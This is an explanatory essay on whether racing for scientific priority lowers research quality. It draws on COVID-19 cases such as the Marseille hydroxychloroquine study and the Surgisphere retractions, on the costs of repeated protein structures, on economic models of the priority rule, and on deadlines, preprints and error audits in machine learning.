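Two other reviews used a better comparison group, papers on other subjects from the same months. *Following the science?* covered four leading medical journals from February to May 2020 and rated 33 percent of COVID-19 papers as having a low risk of bias, against 73 percent of other papers. *Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* also found lower quality in COVID-19 papers than in other papers from the same top journals. The pandemic disrupted every kind of research, so general disruption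 is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Ten days in Marseille

On March 20, 2020, a journal published a small study from a Marseille hospital institute led by the microbiologist Didier Raoult. Gautret, Lagier and colleagues (2020) reported in *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* that hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, cleared the virus from patients' noses and throats. After six days, 70 percent of treated patients tested negative, compared with 12.5 percent of untreated ones. All six patients who also took the antibiotic azithromycin tested negative. The paper recommended giving both drugs to COVID-19 patients.

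An ethics committee approved the study on March 6, and the team submitted its paper on March 16. The main outcome was a test on the sixth day, so every patient in the analysis must have joined within about five days of approval. The journal accepted the paper on March 17, according to *COVID-19 Research*.

Gautret and colleagues calculated that their study needed 48 patients, but they analysed only 36. They planned to follow the patients for 14 days but reported results at day six. They said they were publishing "for ethical reasons", because their results were so clear and the need for a drug so urgent.

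Six more patients had started hydroxychloroquine, but the team left them out because they stopped treatment early. Three had gone to intensive care, one had died, one had left the hospital and one had stopped because of nausea. The team didn't lose any untreated patients in this way, but five of the 16 had no test on the sixth day, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019*. The researchers assumed that these five were still infected.

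These choices could have produced most of the effect. Counting the six missing treated patients as failures lowers the success rate from 70 to 54 percent. If the five untreated patients who weren't tested had all cleared the virus, the rate in their group would rise from 12.5 to 44 percent. That is the most unfavourable reading of the data, but a reanalysis that left out patients with missing tests found no difference between the groups either.

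With more time, the team could have recruited the other 12 patients, followed everyone for two weeks and tested the untreated patients properly. But waiting would not have solved the study's other problems. The team had decided at the start not to assign treatment at random. The untreated group included people who had refused the drug and patients at other hospitals, so the two groups were bound to differ. The hospitals may also have read their virus tests differently.

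The paper had an immediate effect. France allowed doctors to use hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 on March 26, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed on March 28 (Triggle and MacDonald, 2025, *COVID-19 and a Tale of Three Drugs*). American doctors prescribed 80 times as much of the drug that month as in March 2019, and people with lupus, who depend on it, faced shortages. President Trump's enthusiasm for the drug also contributed to the demand.

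The hasty result also slowed down better research. Routine use of the drug in France and Italy made it harder to complete trials large enough to show whether it worked, according to *Inaugural Lifestyle Medicine Editorial*.

Critics found the flaws almost immediately. The scientific integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik pointed out the six missing patients on March 24, according to Portside's *Infamous Paper That Popularized Unproven COVID-19 Treatment Finally Retracted*. Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has major methodological shortcomings and is fully irresponsible* (2020) reported that in July the journal published a review that said the results "do not justify any conclusion at all", but did not retract the paper.

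The journal's owners retracted *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (2020) on December 17, 2024, nearly five years after publication. In the retraction notice, they said they could not confirm that the team had waited for ethical approval before enrolling patients. They also concluded that patients should have given informed consent to take azithromycin. Three authors had told the journal they were concerned about how the results were presented and interpreted, but five others disputed the retraction.

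The paper was retracted too late for the penalty to do much to deter haste. Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026) reports that the paper had almost 3,200 citations by January 2026, making it the second most cited retracted article in the world.

### Data that nobody had checked

The next scandal involved a failure to look at the data at all. In May 2020 *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* each published a large study that relied on hospital records from Surgisphere, a small company near Chicago. The *Lancet* paper concluded that hydroxychloroquine didn't help COVID-19 patients and might seriously harm them. The World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug.

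Clinicians and statisticians immediately asked how such a tiny company could have gathered tens of thousands of patient records from hundreds of hospitals, according to MyJoyOnline. Three of the four *Lancet* authors arranged an outside audit, but Surgisphere, whose founder was the fourth author, refused to hand over the full dataset. The three withdrew the paper two weeks after it appeared, saying they could no longer vouch for the data (Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel, 2020, *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*). The other journal retracted its paper at the same time, and that paper's authors admitted that not all of them had been given access to the raw data. *The Lancet*'s editor, Richard Horton, later called his journal's paper "a fabrication".

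Haste may explain why nobody caught the bad data before publication, though it can't explain why the data were bad. The authors could have asked to see the raw records before putting their names on the papers, and reviewers could have asked the questions that outsiders asked within days. The lead author, Mandeep Mehra, blamed his failure to check on his "hope to contribute this research during a time of great need", according to ThePrint. He offered this excuse after a humiliation, so it's weak evidence of his motives, but it resembles the reason the Marseille team gave before anyone had accused them of anything.

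The World Health Organization's trial resumed in early June, so the *Lancet* paper interrupted it for less than two weeks. A third study with Surgisphere data, which appeared only as a preprint, did more lasting harm. It reported that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths, and several Latin American governments authorized the drug partly because of that result.

### Protein structures that anyone could check

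Structural biologists also hurried. The first structure of a protein from the new virus came out in early February 2020, and many more quickly followed, according to *Rapid response to emerging biomedical challenges and threats*. Many teams released their structures in the Protein Data Bank before their papers were ready, so other experts could examine them while the research was still under way.

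*Improving SARS-CoV-2 structures* describes how a group of specialists checked these early releases with new software and sometimes found significant local errors. In some models, a stretch of the protein chain was misaligned with its sequence. In others, a metal ion had the wrong charge. One wrongly modelled bond distorted the surface where an antibody attaches, which could have misled anyone designing a treatment.

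The specialists wrote to the teams responsible and urged them to correct their models. The archive had recently begun to let scientists replace a structure without changing its code. The whole process took a few weeks, according to *Seeing the PDB*, which calls the errors "occasional".

Not all of these errors can be blamed on the pandemic. Gao, Thorn and Thorn (2023), in *Errors in structural biology are not the exception*, point out that mistakes occur throughout the archive. The specialists also examined the structures of one virus unusually closely, so they would have found errors even if nobody had hurried. Without the same checks on ordinary structures, we can't tell whether the rushed ones were worse.

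The corrections show that early release can limit the harm from haste. Other teams often carry a mistake in a protein model into the structures they build from it, so a quick correction improves those too. But early release helps in this way only when outsiders can test the result. Anyone could compare a protein model with the experimental data and the known geometry of proteins, whereas Surgisphere's critics could only say that its data looked implausible.

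### Fast work that held up

The Marseille team had said it could not wait, but the British RECOVERY trial soon tested hydroxychloroquine properly, by randomly assigning hospital patients to different treatments or to ordinary care. By early June 2020 the trial had recruited about 11,000 people, including 1,542 in the hydroxychloroquine group. On June 5 its leaders announced that the drug did not reduce deaths and stopped enrolling patients to receive it, according to *COVID-19 therapeutics*. The FDA withdrew the drug's authorization ten days later.

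RECOVERY therefore settled the question 11 weeks after the Marseille paper, with 77 times as many treated patients as that paper had analysed. It saved time by recruiting quickly and announcing results before journal publication, while keeping randomization and independent monitoring. It also found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Most early studies were not like this, as the six weak trials in Jung and colleagues' sample show, but RECOVERY proves that a careful study didn't have to be slow.

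Preprints also turned out better than many people had feared. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021, of which 119 later appeared in journals. The outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions had changed in 55 percent of these, but the main conclusion had changed in only two.

*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* is less reassuring. Of 139 studies with more than one version, 24 percent changed the conclusion in their abstract. In 21 percent, the estimated effect moved by at least a tenth or gained or lost statistical significance. The paper covered observational studies as well as trials, and it also compared successive versions of the same preprint. Some of the changes may reflect new patients, since the sample size also changed in a third of the studies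 whose results changed.

Neither study can show whether the conclusions were right. The journal version usually comes from the same team with much the same data, so a mistaken conclusion can pass from preprint to article unchanged. The Marseille paper and both retracted Surgisphere papers had passed peer review. The comparisons do suggest that scientists lose little reliability by posting a trial before review instead of waiting for a journal.

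If ordinary review seldom changes a paper's main conclusion, the shorter reviews behind the 13-day acceptances of 2020 probably caused only part of the gap in quality. A reviewer can't lengthen a study's patient follow-up. The journal can only reject the paper or tell the team to resubmit later.

### Urgency, credit and volume

At least three things pushed researchers toward weaker work in 2020. People were dying, the first team with an important result could expect fame, and there were far more papers than anyone could check.

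The evidence for urgency is the most direct, because scientists named it as their reason. Urgency can also justify some loss of quality. If a rough answer now helps doctors more than a good one next year, a low score on a checklist may reflect a sensible choice. That defence works for an early description of symptoms, but less well for a recommendation, based on 20 patients, to treat everyone with a drug.

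A large volume of research can produce false results even when nobody rushes. By June 30, 2020, the American registry of clinical trials listed 230 COVID-19 trials involving hydroxychloroquine. If the drug did nothing and each trial used the usual 5 percent threshold, about six would appear to show a benefit by chance. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* argues that testing so many ideas, often with little reason to expect them to work, helps explain the early false hopes. A surge in papers also leaves fewer competent reviewers for each one.

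Competition for credit is much harder to isolate. Jung and colleagues didn't record whether a team had a rival or feared one. Comparing COVID-19 papers with other papers from the same months doesn't isolate it either, because the COVID-19 papers were more urgent and more numerous as well as more contested. Hill and Stein faced a milder version of this problem, because most of the proteins they studied weren't urgent.

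The Marseille team may well have wanted to be first. Its paper cites a Chinese trial that had already reported good results with chloroquine, a close relative of hydroxychloroquine, so the team knew that others were working on the same idea. But it would have had a reason to publish quickly even if no one else had been studying the drug.

Fear of being scooped tends to make scientists secretive, yet many structural biology teams released their structures early. They may have cared more about the pandemic than about credit, although a dated public release also helps a team claim priority. Separating these motives would require comparing teams that worked on equally urgent questions but had different numbers of rivals.

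## Is faster, rougher science worth the cost?

Racing makes results rougher but also brings them out sooner, so it could be worthwhile overall. Defenders of the priority rule also say that it gets scientists to publish, rewards hard work and stops everyone from trying the same approach. Some of these benefits may depend on the winner getting much more credit than the loser, but others would remain if the loser got nearly as much.

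### The case for the priority rule

The argument about publishing comes from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David. Their *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) describes scientists as adding to a stock of knowledge that everyone can use, and technologists as trying to profit from what they know. A scientist who keeps a finding secret adds nothing to the stock. The priority rule discourages secrecy because she gets no credit until she publishes. Dasgupta and David returned to the subject in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), who built on their work, call the rule an incentive scheme for disclosure.

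The rule also rewards effort. A university can't easily see how hard a scientist works, but it can see who published first.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher defended competition on different grounds in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use x-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models from toy parts. X-rays are more likely to work, so chemists who care only about the truth all choose x-rays. But in Kitcher's story only the models could have succeeded, so those chemists never find the structure. The chemists in a neighbouring country just want to win a prize for finding it. They split between the two methods, because each chemist has a smaller chance of winning with a method that many others are using.

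In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that n people make a method work is p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's promise and k is how quickly extra people raise that chance. At most one method can work, and everyone using it is equally likely to win the prize. Suppose 100 chemists are trying to find a molecule's structure using either x-rays or models, with p at 0.5 for x-rays and 0.3 for models, and k at 0.1 for both. If all 100 use x-rays, each has a 0.5 percent chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to models alone has a chance of almost 3 percent. Others follow until switching no longer helps, which leaves 63 chemists on x-rays and 37 on models. The chance that somebody finds the structure rises from 50 to 79 percent, and no other division would do noticeably better.

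This fails when a method needs many people working on it to have any real chance of success. A chemist who switches to it alone gains nothing, so nobody goes first. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads can solve the problem by moving a whole group to it at once.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) uses a similar argument to explain why the priority rule gives so little to anyone but the winner. Strevens argues that the rule works especially well when a second success adds little to what society gained from the first.

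But a second success is often worth having. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Kitcher's and Strevens's arguments assume that findings will hold up when repeated. Many don't, and the priority rule discourages scientists from checking. The second team may also do the work better. Hill and Stein quote the geneticist Svante Pääbo, who complained that even scientists who publish a better second paper seem to be "mopping up the details" after someone else's breakthrough.

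The rule doesn't always reward whoever was first, either. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) gives the example of the "Schelling model", which uses a checkerboard to show how neighbourhoods become segregated. James Sakoda published a more general version in the same journal one issue before Thomas Schelling, and had begun the work in a dissertation twenty years earlier. Schelling later wrote a popular book and got the credit. Rubin and Schneider argue that scientists credit whoever they happen to have heard of, which favours the well connected and can push researchers away from the best division of labour.

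### Which benefits need a large premium?

Scientists will disclose their results as long as publishing is rewarded, even if publishing first earns no extra credit. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who expects to split the credit evenly with a rival still publishes once further work stops being worthwhile. A premium for being first makes her publish earlier, which helps only if she would otherwise have waited longer than is best for society.

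Kitcher's division of labour doesn't need a large premium either. If everyone using the successful method shared the prize equally, each chemist's expected reward would be the same as before, so chemists who don't mind risk would still split 63 to 37. But the total credit has to be limited. If everyone on the successful method got a full prize, crowding wouldn't reduce anyone's reward, and all 100 would use x-rays.

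The case for a large premium is stronger when the aim is to encourage effort, but even then it depends on the kind of luck involved. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) show in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* that giving everything to the winner produces the most effort when extreme luck is very rare, but sharing the prize produces more when extreme luck is more common. A little extra work then has less effect on who comes first, so a prize for first place alone does less to encourage it.

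A premium may also encourage scientists to start projects. In a 2021 presentation, Hill and Stein point out that a more even split leads scientists to work longer on a project but may reduce their investment in starting it. In the earlier worked example, with a 70–30 split and a 50 percent chance of a rival, a scientist who starts a project can expect 60 percent of the credit, because she receives the winner's 70 percent whenever no rival appears. With an even split she can expect only 50 percent, because in the model even a scientist with no rival gets only the winner's share. She would do better work under the even split, but the project would still be worth about 12 percent less to her.

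If the result matters much more to society than to the scientist, she may already be investing too little. The best premium could then be above zero, even though a premium makes scientists rush.

### Work that others can build on

Rushing a result does less harm if the next team can use it. Hill and Stein illustrate this with Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who began collecting egg samples in 1958 to compare bird species. Two years later he published a survey of more than 5,000 proteins from over 700 species. If fear of a rival had made him publish a year earlier with only 350 species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating any of his work.

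Protein structures are different because a team that wants to improve on a rushed one has to start almost from scratch. In Hill and Stein's example, a crystallographer can reach a resolution of 2.5 Å in a year, or only 3.0 Å in six months. If she rushes, another team that wants 2.5 Å needs new crystals, new data and a new model, which takes a full year. Together the teams spend 18 months on what one could have done in 12, and the better structure arrives at least six months late.

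The second team could avoid this only if the first team had good crystals and had merely stopped refining too soon. Clinical trials can be just as hard to repair. In AstraZeneca's trial of its COVID-19 vaccine, some volunteers accidentally received half doses, a mistake that Hill and Stein attribute to time pressure. Correcting the study would have meant starting again with new volunteers.

### What repeating the structures cost

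Hill and Stein tried to estimate how much structural biologists have spent redoing rushed work. They assume that a repeat costs about as much as a careful first attempt would have. The wasted money is then whatever was spent on the rushed first attempt, which in their example is the first six months of work.

Hill and Stein put that cost at $120,000 per structure in 2024 dollars. The figure comes from a 2017 report for the Protein Data Bank, which said the true cost was unknown and assumed $100,000. Other estimates they collected are higher. The Structural Genomics Consortium spent $150 million on its first 1,000 structures, or about $214,000 each in 2024 dollars. An industry article from 2003 implies at least $237,000.

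The number of repeats is much less certain than the price. Hill and Stein first count a structure as a repeat if the archive already held every molecule in it, then apply increasingly strict definitions.

| Repeats counted | Number | Cost at $120,000 each | Cost at $80,000 to $160,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repeats | 54,816 | $6.6 billion | $4.4–8.8 billion |
| Only those outside priority races | 54,172 | $6.5 billion | $4.3–8.7 billion |
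| Outside races, with at least one molecule better than in the first structure | 20,420 | $2.5 billion | $1.6–3.3 billion |
| Outside races, with every molecule better | 18,963 | $2.3 billion | $1.5–3.0 billion |

The full range is therefore $1.5 to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. The paper's online appendix gives larger counts for the last two rows, 23,318 and 21,793, which would raise those costs by about 15 percent. Hill and Stein don't explain the difference.

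The repeats improved the archive. Hill and Stein estimated how good the structures would have been if structural genomics groups, which have little reason to race, had solved them first. The best later versions closed about 75 percent of the gap between the original structures and that estimate. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1.

### How much of the cost is due to racing?

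Hill and Stein suggest that without racing, structural biologists could have avoided roughly 13 to 40 percent of their spending. The upper figure is far too high, because it includes the cost of every repeat structure, as if each were made to fix a poor original. Scientists often solve a protein's structure again for other reasons. A chemist who wants to see how a possible drug sits in a protein needs a structure with the drug attached, however good the original was.

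The stricter definitions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because they count repeats that were better, whatever the scientists' reason for making them. Only 38 percent of the repeats outside races improved on the first structure at all. If scientists had repeated structures for unrelated reasons and done the work equally well, about half would have been better by chance. Some teams may have tried to improve a structure and failed, but such a low success rate suggests that most had another purpose. Some of the improvements were probably accidental or came from better equipment.

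Hill and Stein also compare every repeat with the first structure rather than with the best one so far. Suppose that a rushed structure at 3.0 Å is followed by repeats at 2.5, 2.7 and 2.6 Å, and that the other quality scores improve too. All three repeats count as improvements, costing $360,000 in total. But the last two weren't needed to improve on the 3.0 Å structure, because the 2.5 Å one already had. A careful first attempt would probably have saved only $120,000.

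The definitions also don't exclude proteins that structural genomics groups solved first, without racing. Hill and Stein acknowledge that the second team may save time by starting from the first structure. If only a quarter of the repeats in the strictest group fixed rushed work, the cost would be about $570 million.

The 75 percent figure has a related weakness. Hill and Stein take the best version of each protein's structure, and a protein that scientists solve many times is likely to have at least one good version. The archive does contain those better structures, but some of the recovery would have happened even if nobody had set out to fix the poor ones.

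The estimate also leaves out the years that other scientists spend waiting for a better structure and the delays to drugs that poor structures cause. Using the higher estimates of cost per structure would raise the total as well. Hill and Stein present their range only as a guide to the order of magnitude, but even a total in the billions depends on counting repeats that racing may not have caused.

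### What is a structure worth six months early?

The estimate also doesn't subtract the benefit of having a rough structure sooner. In the 3.0 Å example, rushing gives other scientists a rough structure after six months instead of a careful one after 12. If a better version follows after the average 3.1 years, they spend about 2.6 of those years using the rough structure when they could have had the careful one.

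For the gain from rushing to match the loss, the rough structure must be worth at least 84 percent as much per year as the careful one, or 50 percent if another team starts the repeat immediately and finishes in a year. In both cases, rushing must also bring enough extra benefit to cover the $120,000 wasted on the first attempt. If rushing saves only the 2.4 months that Hill and Stein measured for important proteins, the rough structure must be worth 94 percent as much, although their measurement leaves out the time spent growing crystals.

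Many biologists could accept that loss, but a chemist designing a drug might not, because 3.0 Å misses the suggested threshold of 2.5 Å. For many drug targets, rushing is therefore not worthwhile unless the need is urgent. Hill and Stein describe the rapid release of the coronavirus spike protein's structure as a key input to vaccine development. A few months' delay could have been far worse than having to determine the structure again.

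### Why Hill and Stein don't name an ideal level of competition

Knowing exactly how much harm rushing does wouldn't be enough to decide how competitive science should be. Hill and Stein decline to say, because competition has other effects that they didn't measure. It probably makes scientists work harder, and it may attract better ones. It may also crowd too many scientists into the same promising areas, discourage collaboration and leave them less time to think.

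A reform can reduce rushing without resolving the rest of this trade-off. If scoop protection gives the loser of a race more credit without giving the winner less, scientists have less reason to rush and more reason to start projects. They also have less reason to avoid crowded problems, which would weaken the division of labour that Kitcher hoped for.

Crystallographers once had a different solution, which was to avoid competing for the same structure. In the field's early days, a team that had crystallized a protein could announce it and then take its time working out the structure, because other teams usually left it alone. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and crystallographers now keep their projects secret.

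Preprints let a scientist claim a discovery before a journal has checked it. *Priority of discovery in the life sciences* divides priority into disclosure, when a scientist releases a discovery, and validation, when others assess it. Biology journals have traditionally combined disclosure with a first round of validation. Preprints separate the two, so journal delays matter less to the race, but a scientist still has a reason to post before her rival does.

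Sharing raw data lowers the cost of repairing a hasty analysis, though not a hasty experiment.

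## Do deadlines and quick preprints weaken machine learning research?

Machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn from data, publish mostly at annual conferences. The three largest general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, with submission deadlines usually in May, January and September respectively. Researchers can also post a paper on arXiv, a free online archive of preprints, as soon as they have written it.

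*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes the pace of AI research as "deadline after deadline" and contrasts it with other computational sciences, where researchers send work to journals whenever it is ready. Some AI groups that share computers give priority to whoever has the nearest deadline.

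Machine learning researchers have complained about hasty work for years. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticized researchers who presented speculation as explanation or didn't work out which part of a new method produced the improvement. They suspected that the causes were the field's rapid growth, its shortage of experienced reviewers and its rewards for eye-catching results. In 2020 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, wrote that deadlines push researchers to submit papers before checking them properly. He proposed that researchers submit first to a journal with fast review, and that conferences choose from the papers it accepted.

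### What a deadline does to a race

Suppose a team needs two more weeks to check its results, and each month there is a 3 percent chance that a rival publishes the same result. If the team is writing for a journal, the checks delay the paper by two weeks and add about 1.5 percentage points to its risk of being scooped. If a conference deadline falls tomorrow, the checks delay the paper by about four months, until the next large conference, and add about 11 percentage points.

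But a deadline also removes the reward for being slightly ahead. Two papers submitted to the same conference come out at about the same time, whichever team finished first. A team that finishes in August gains nothing by submitting before a September deadline, so it may as well use the extra weeks for checks. In Hill and Stein's model, delay always reduces a scientist's expected credit. With deadlines, delay hardly reduces it for most of the year but reduces it a great deal in the last few days.

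Deadlines also make people hurry when they have no rival. A student who needs one more paper to graduate faces the same four-month wait.

### Planting a flag

Preprints can relieve this pressure. A team that misses the deadline can finish its checks, post the paper two weeks later and have a dated claim to the result.

But rivals can post preprints too. A competing paper may then appear on any day, rather than at a roughly predictable time, so being a few days ahead matters again. A team can also claim priority with just a readable draft.

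Researchers call it flag-planting when someone posts a rough paper mainly to claim an idea. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg complained about the habit in a widely read 2017 post about a paper on computer-generated text. Whether flag-planting lowers quality depends on what the authors do next. Once they have claimed the idea, they have less reason to hurry and can replace the draft on arXiv with a better version. But they may instead move on to the next idea and leave readers with the rough version.

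ICLR gives scooped authors some protection. It tells reviewers not to penalize authors for failing to compare their work with papers published in the previous four months, and to excuse them for not knowing about papers that are only on arXiv. This helps a scooped team get its paper accepted, but readers may still give most of the credit to whoever posted first.

### What the audits found

A fair test of a machine learning model uses data that the model has never seen. Data leakage happens when information from the test data gets into the training data, which makes the model look better than it is. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage or similar errors in 294 papers. Their online list later grew to 648 papers in 30 fields. They also reran studies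 that used complex models to predict civil wars. After they fixed the leakage, the complex models did no better than a decades-old statistical method.

This list includes only known cases, so it doesn't show how common leakage is. Many of the papers come from medicine and other fields that use machine learning but publish in journals, so conference deadlines can't be the main cause.

Weak baselines are another common problem. A baseline is the older method that a new one has to beat, and authors often spend weeks adjusting their own method but hardly any time on the old one. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 new methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods often beat six of those. Haste may contribute, but even authors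 with plenty of time have a reason to neglect the baseline, because improving it can only make their own method look worse.

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the AI model GPT-5 to check 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR for errors with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, faulty calculations and text that contradicts a table. One ICLR paper, for example, said its dataset had 30 million pairs of items, when it had about 0.3 million. A second pass removed false alarms and marked mistakes that might affect a paper's results or mislead readers.

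| | Submissions | Mistakes per paper, earliest sample | Mistakes per paper, 2025 | Papers with a potentially serious mistake, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Annual deadline | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 31% |
| ICLR | Annual deadline | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 24% |
| TMLR | Any time | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36% |

The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83 percent. They also planted 90 errors in their own papers, and the system found 60 percent of them. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the average paper contains about 6.5 mistakes, not the 4.7 the system reported. Most are minor. Longer papers have more room for mistakes, but the number at NeurIPS still rose even when the system checked only the first ten pages of each paper.

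Bianchi and colleagues suggest in their introduction that authors make mistakes because they are racing to meet deadlines, but they don't test this, and their figures give it little support. TMLR has no deadlines, yet its papers had more mistakes on average than those of either conference, partly because the TMLR papers are all recent. In 2025 TMLR fell between the two conferences, and with only 100 or 200 papers from each, the differences could easily be due to chance. TMLR may also receive longer papers, or papers that conferences have rejected, so this comparison doesn't rule out some harm from deadlines.

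Other audits look for invented references, which AI writing tools often produce. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that 300 papers from language processing conferences and their workshops cite works that don't exist. An author who leaves in an invented reference was careless not to check the reference list, but may not have had a rival.

### Do early papers turn out better?

If deadlines lower quality, papers submitted early might be better than last-minute ones. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 28,086 submissions to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. The conference accepted about 44 percent of papers submitted at least a week early and about 43 percent of last-minute ones. Reviewers also gave the early papers slightly higher scores and disagreed about them less.

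The researchers say timing strongly affects outcomes, but the correlation between early submission and acceptance was only 0.05, so timing accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Both groups did better than the overall average of 39 percent, so papers submitted in between must have done worse than average. But a different test in the same paper found that last-day papers did worse than those from the previous two weeks.

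Even a large gap would be hard to interpret. Organized authors may both submit early and write better papers. Authors can usually upload a draft early and keep revising it until the deadline, so an early submission may not have been finished early. Acceptance is also a poor measure of quality. In 2014 NeurIPS sent the same 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them.

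Jung, Pyeon and colleagues also looked at when authors posted their papers on arXiv. Papers posted at or after submission had an acceptance rate 6.4 percentage points higher than papers posted earlier. This may be because some authors post a paper only once a conference has accepted it, which would raise the rate for late preprints, and because another conference has already rejected some of the early preprints. The gap could also mean that papers posted early to claim an idea are worse, but the first two explanations are simpler.

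*Last but not Least* (2010), an older study of physicists, found the opposite pattern in citations. In theoretical high-energy physics, papers submitted to arXiv in the last 20 minutes before its daily cutoff later received a median of 19.5 citations, significantly more than other papers that appeared at the end of the day's list. The study found no such difference in a closely related field, and it suggests that theorists may feel more competition and hurry to claim priority. If so, the hurried papers were more highly cited, but citation counts don't show whether they were also less careful.

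### Astronomers and arXiv

Astronomers also use arXiv, and they hurry even though they publish mainly in journals, which have no annual deadline. Heuritsch (2018), in *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy*, interviewed nine people at Leiden Observatory, from master's students to professors.

Some deadlines have nothing to do with rivals. Astronomers have to apply for time on large telescopes, and it helps to have published the results of their last observations. One professor said this sometimes leads to "half-baked" papers, but defended them because they make the data public sooner.

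Other deadlines came directly from the risk of being scooped. Astronomers usually have their observations to themselves for six months or a year, after which anyone can use them. One postdoc felt pressure to publish before that period ended. A professor said a team may also decide to publish immediately when it hears that a rival is about to publish.

The interviewees thought hurrying did some damage. The postdoc had seen authors skip "obvious tests" that would have taken a little time. Another professor admitted publishing results that one or two more observations would have improved significantly. But they blamed the general pressure to produce papers at least as much as competition with particular teams. We can't infer how common any of this is from interviews with nine people at one observatory.

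For *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy*, Heuritsch (2021) interviewed 19 more astronomers from several countries. One said competition kept him "always in a kind of hurry" and left him no time to think. Several said it was normal to publish results they weren't fully sure of. Despite arXiv, they depended on refereed journals for recognition. One astronomer disagreed with a referee over how to interpret her results, and another group published the same research first. A machine learning researcher would probably have posted the paper before any referee saw it.

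So scientists can feel rushed even where a preprint alone earns little recognition. For *Reflexive Behaviour* (2021), Heuritsch also surveyed astronomers worldwide and received 3,509 responses. Publication pressure explained 10 percent of the variation in misconduct. This finding concerns pressure to publish a lot, not pressure to publish first.

### Too many papers and too few reviewers

The number of machine learning papers has grown enormously, which could lower quality even if researchers weren't racing to publish first. ICLR received 1,013 submissions for its 2018 meeting and 19,619 for 2026. Monthly submissions to arXiv as a whole nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Wen Le (闻乐, 2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold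 between 2024 and 2026.

In October 2026 arXiv began to limit everyone to two submissions a month, including any it rejects. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv decides how to handle authors who use AI tools. It hasn't reduced total submissions so far. arXiv received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

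The limit could also affect races to publish, though arXiv introduced it to control the volume of submissions. Researchers who can post only twice a month have a reason not to waste a submission on a half-finished idea. But someone who has already posted twice must wait until the next month, even if a rival is about to publish.

The growth also makes reviewing worse. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) found that reviewers who missed their deadlines at NeurIPS in 2014 gave papers higher quality scores on average. They may have read less critically because they were in a hurry, in which case more mistakes would get through even if authors took as much care as before. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML now expect authors to help with reviewing and can reject the papers of those who neglect it.

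AI tools add to both problems because they make papers quicker to write. In late 2025 arXiv tightened its rules on review articles and opinion pieces in computer science, after what 404 Media calls an "onslaught" of AI-generated research. CERN Courier (2026) reports that since 2026, authors who post unchecked AI output, such as invented references, have risked a year's suspension. After the suspension, they can post a paper only once a reputable outlet has accepted it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. That would be a serious penalty for researchers who fear being scooped, because they could no longer use arXiv to claim a result before review. ICLR also requires authors to disclose their use of AI.

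### How to isolate the effect of racing

Nobody seems to have measured how much racing to publish itself lowers the quality of machine learning papers. The number of papers, the use of AI and probably the number of rivals have grown together, so any of them could explain the rise in mistakes.

A past rule change might help to separate them. Until early 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, barred authors from posting preprints from a month before the submission deadline until it had decided on their papers. If rushing out preprints to claim ideas lowers quality, mistakes should have increased more in crowded topics than in quiet ones after the rule was dropped. AI writing tools were spreading at the same time, but they would distort the comparison only if researchers in crowded topics used them differently.

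An experiment would give a clearer answer. A conference could ask teams to register their projects six months before the deadline and choose half of them at random for scoop protection. In a separate draw, it could give half the teams an extra month. Checkers who didn't know which teams had protection or extra time would then count the mistakes and try to reproduce the main results.

If the protected teams made fewer mistakes, fear of being scooped must have been lowering quality, since they had the same deadlines and the same pressure to publish as the others. If the extra month reduced mistakes but the protection didn't, the deadline would be the cause. Judging by how much papers varied in the GPT-5 audit, about 500 teams would be enough to detect a difference of half a mistake per paper. The experiment would probably understate the effect of racing, because a conference can promise to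 accept a scooped paper but can't make other researchers give it equal credit.

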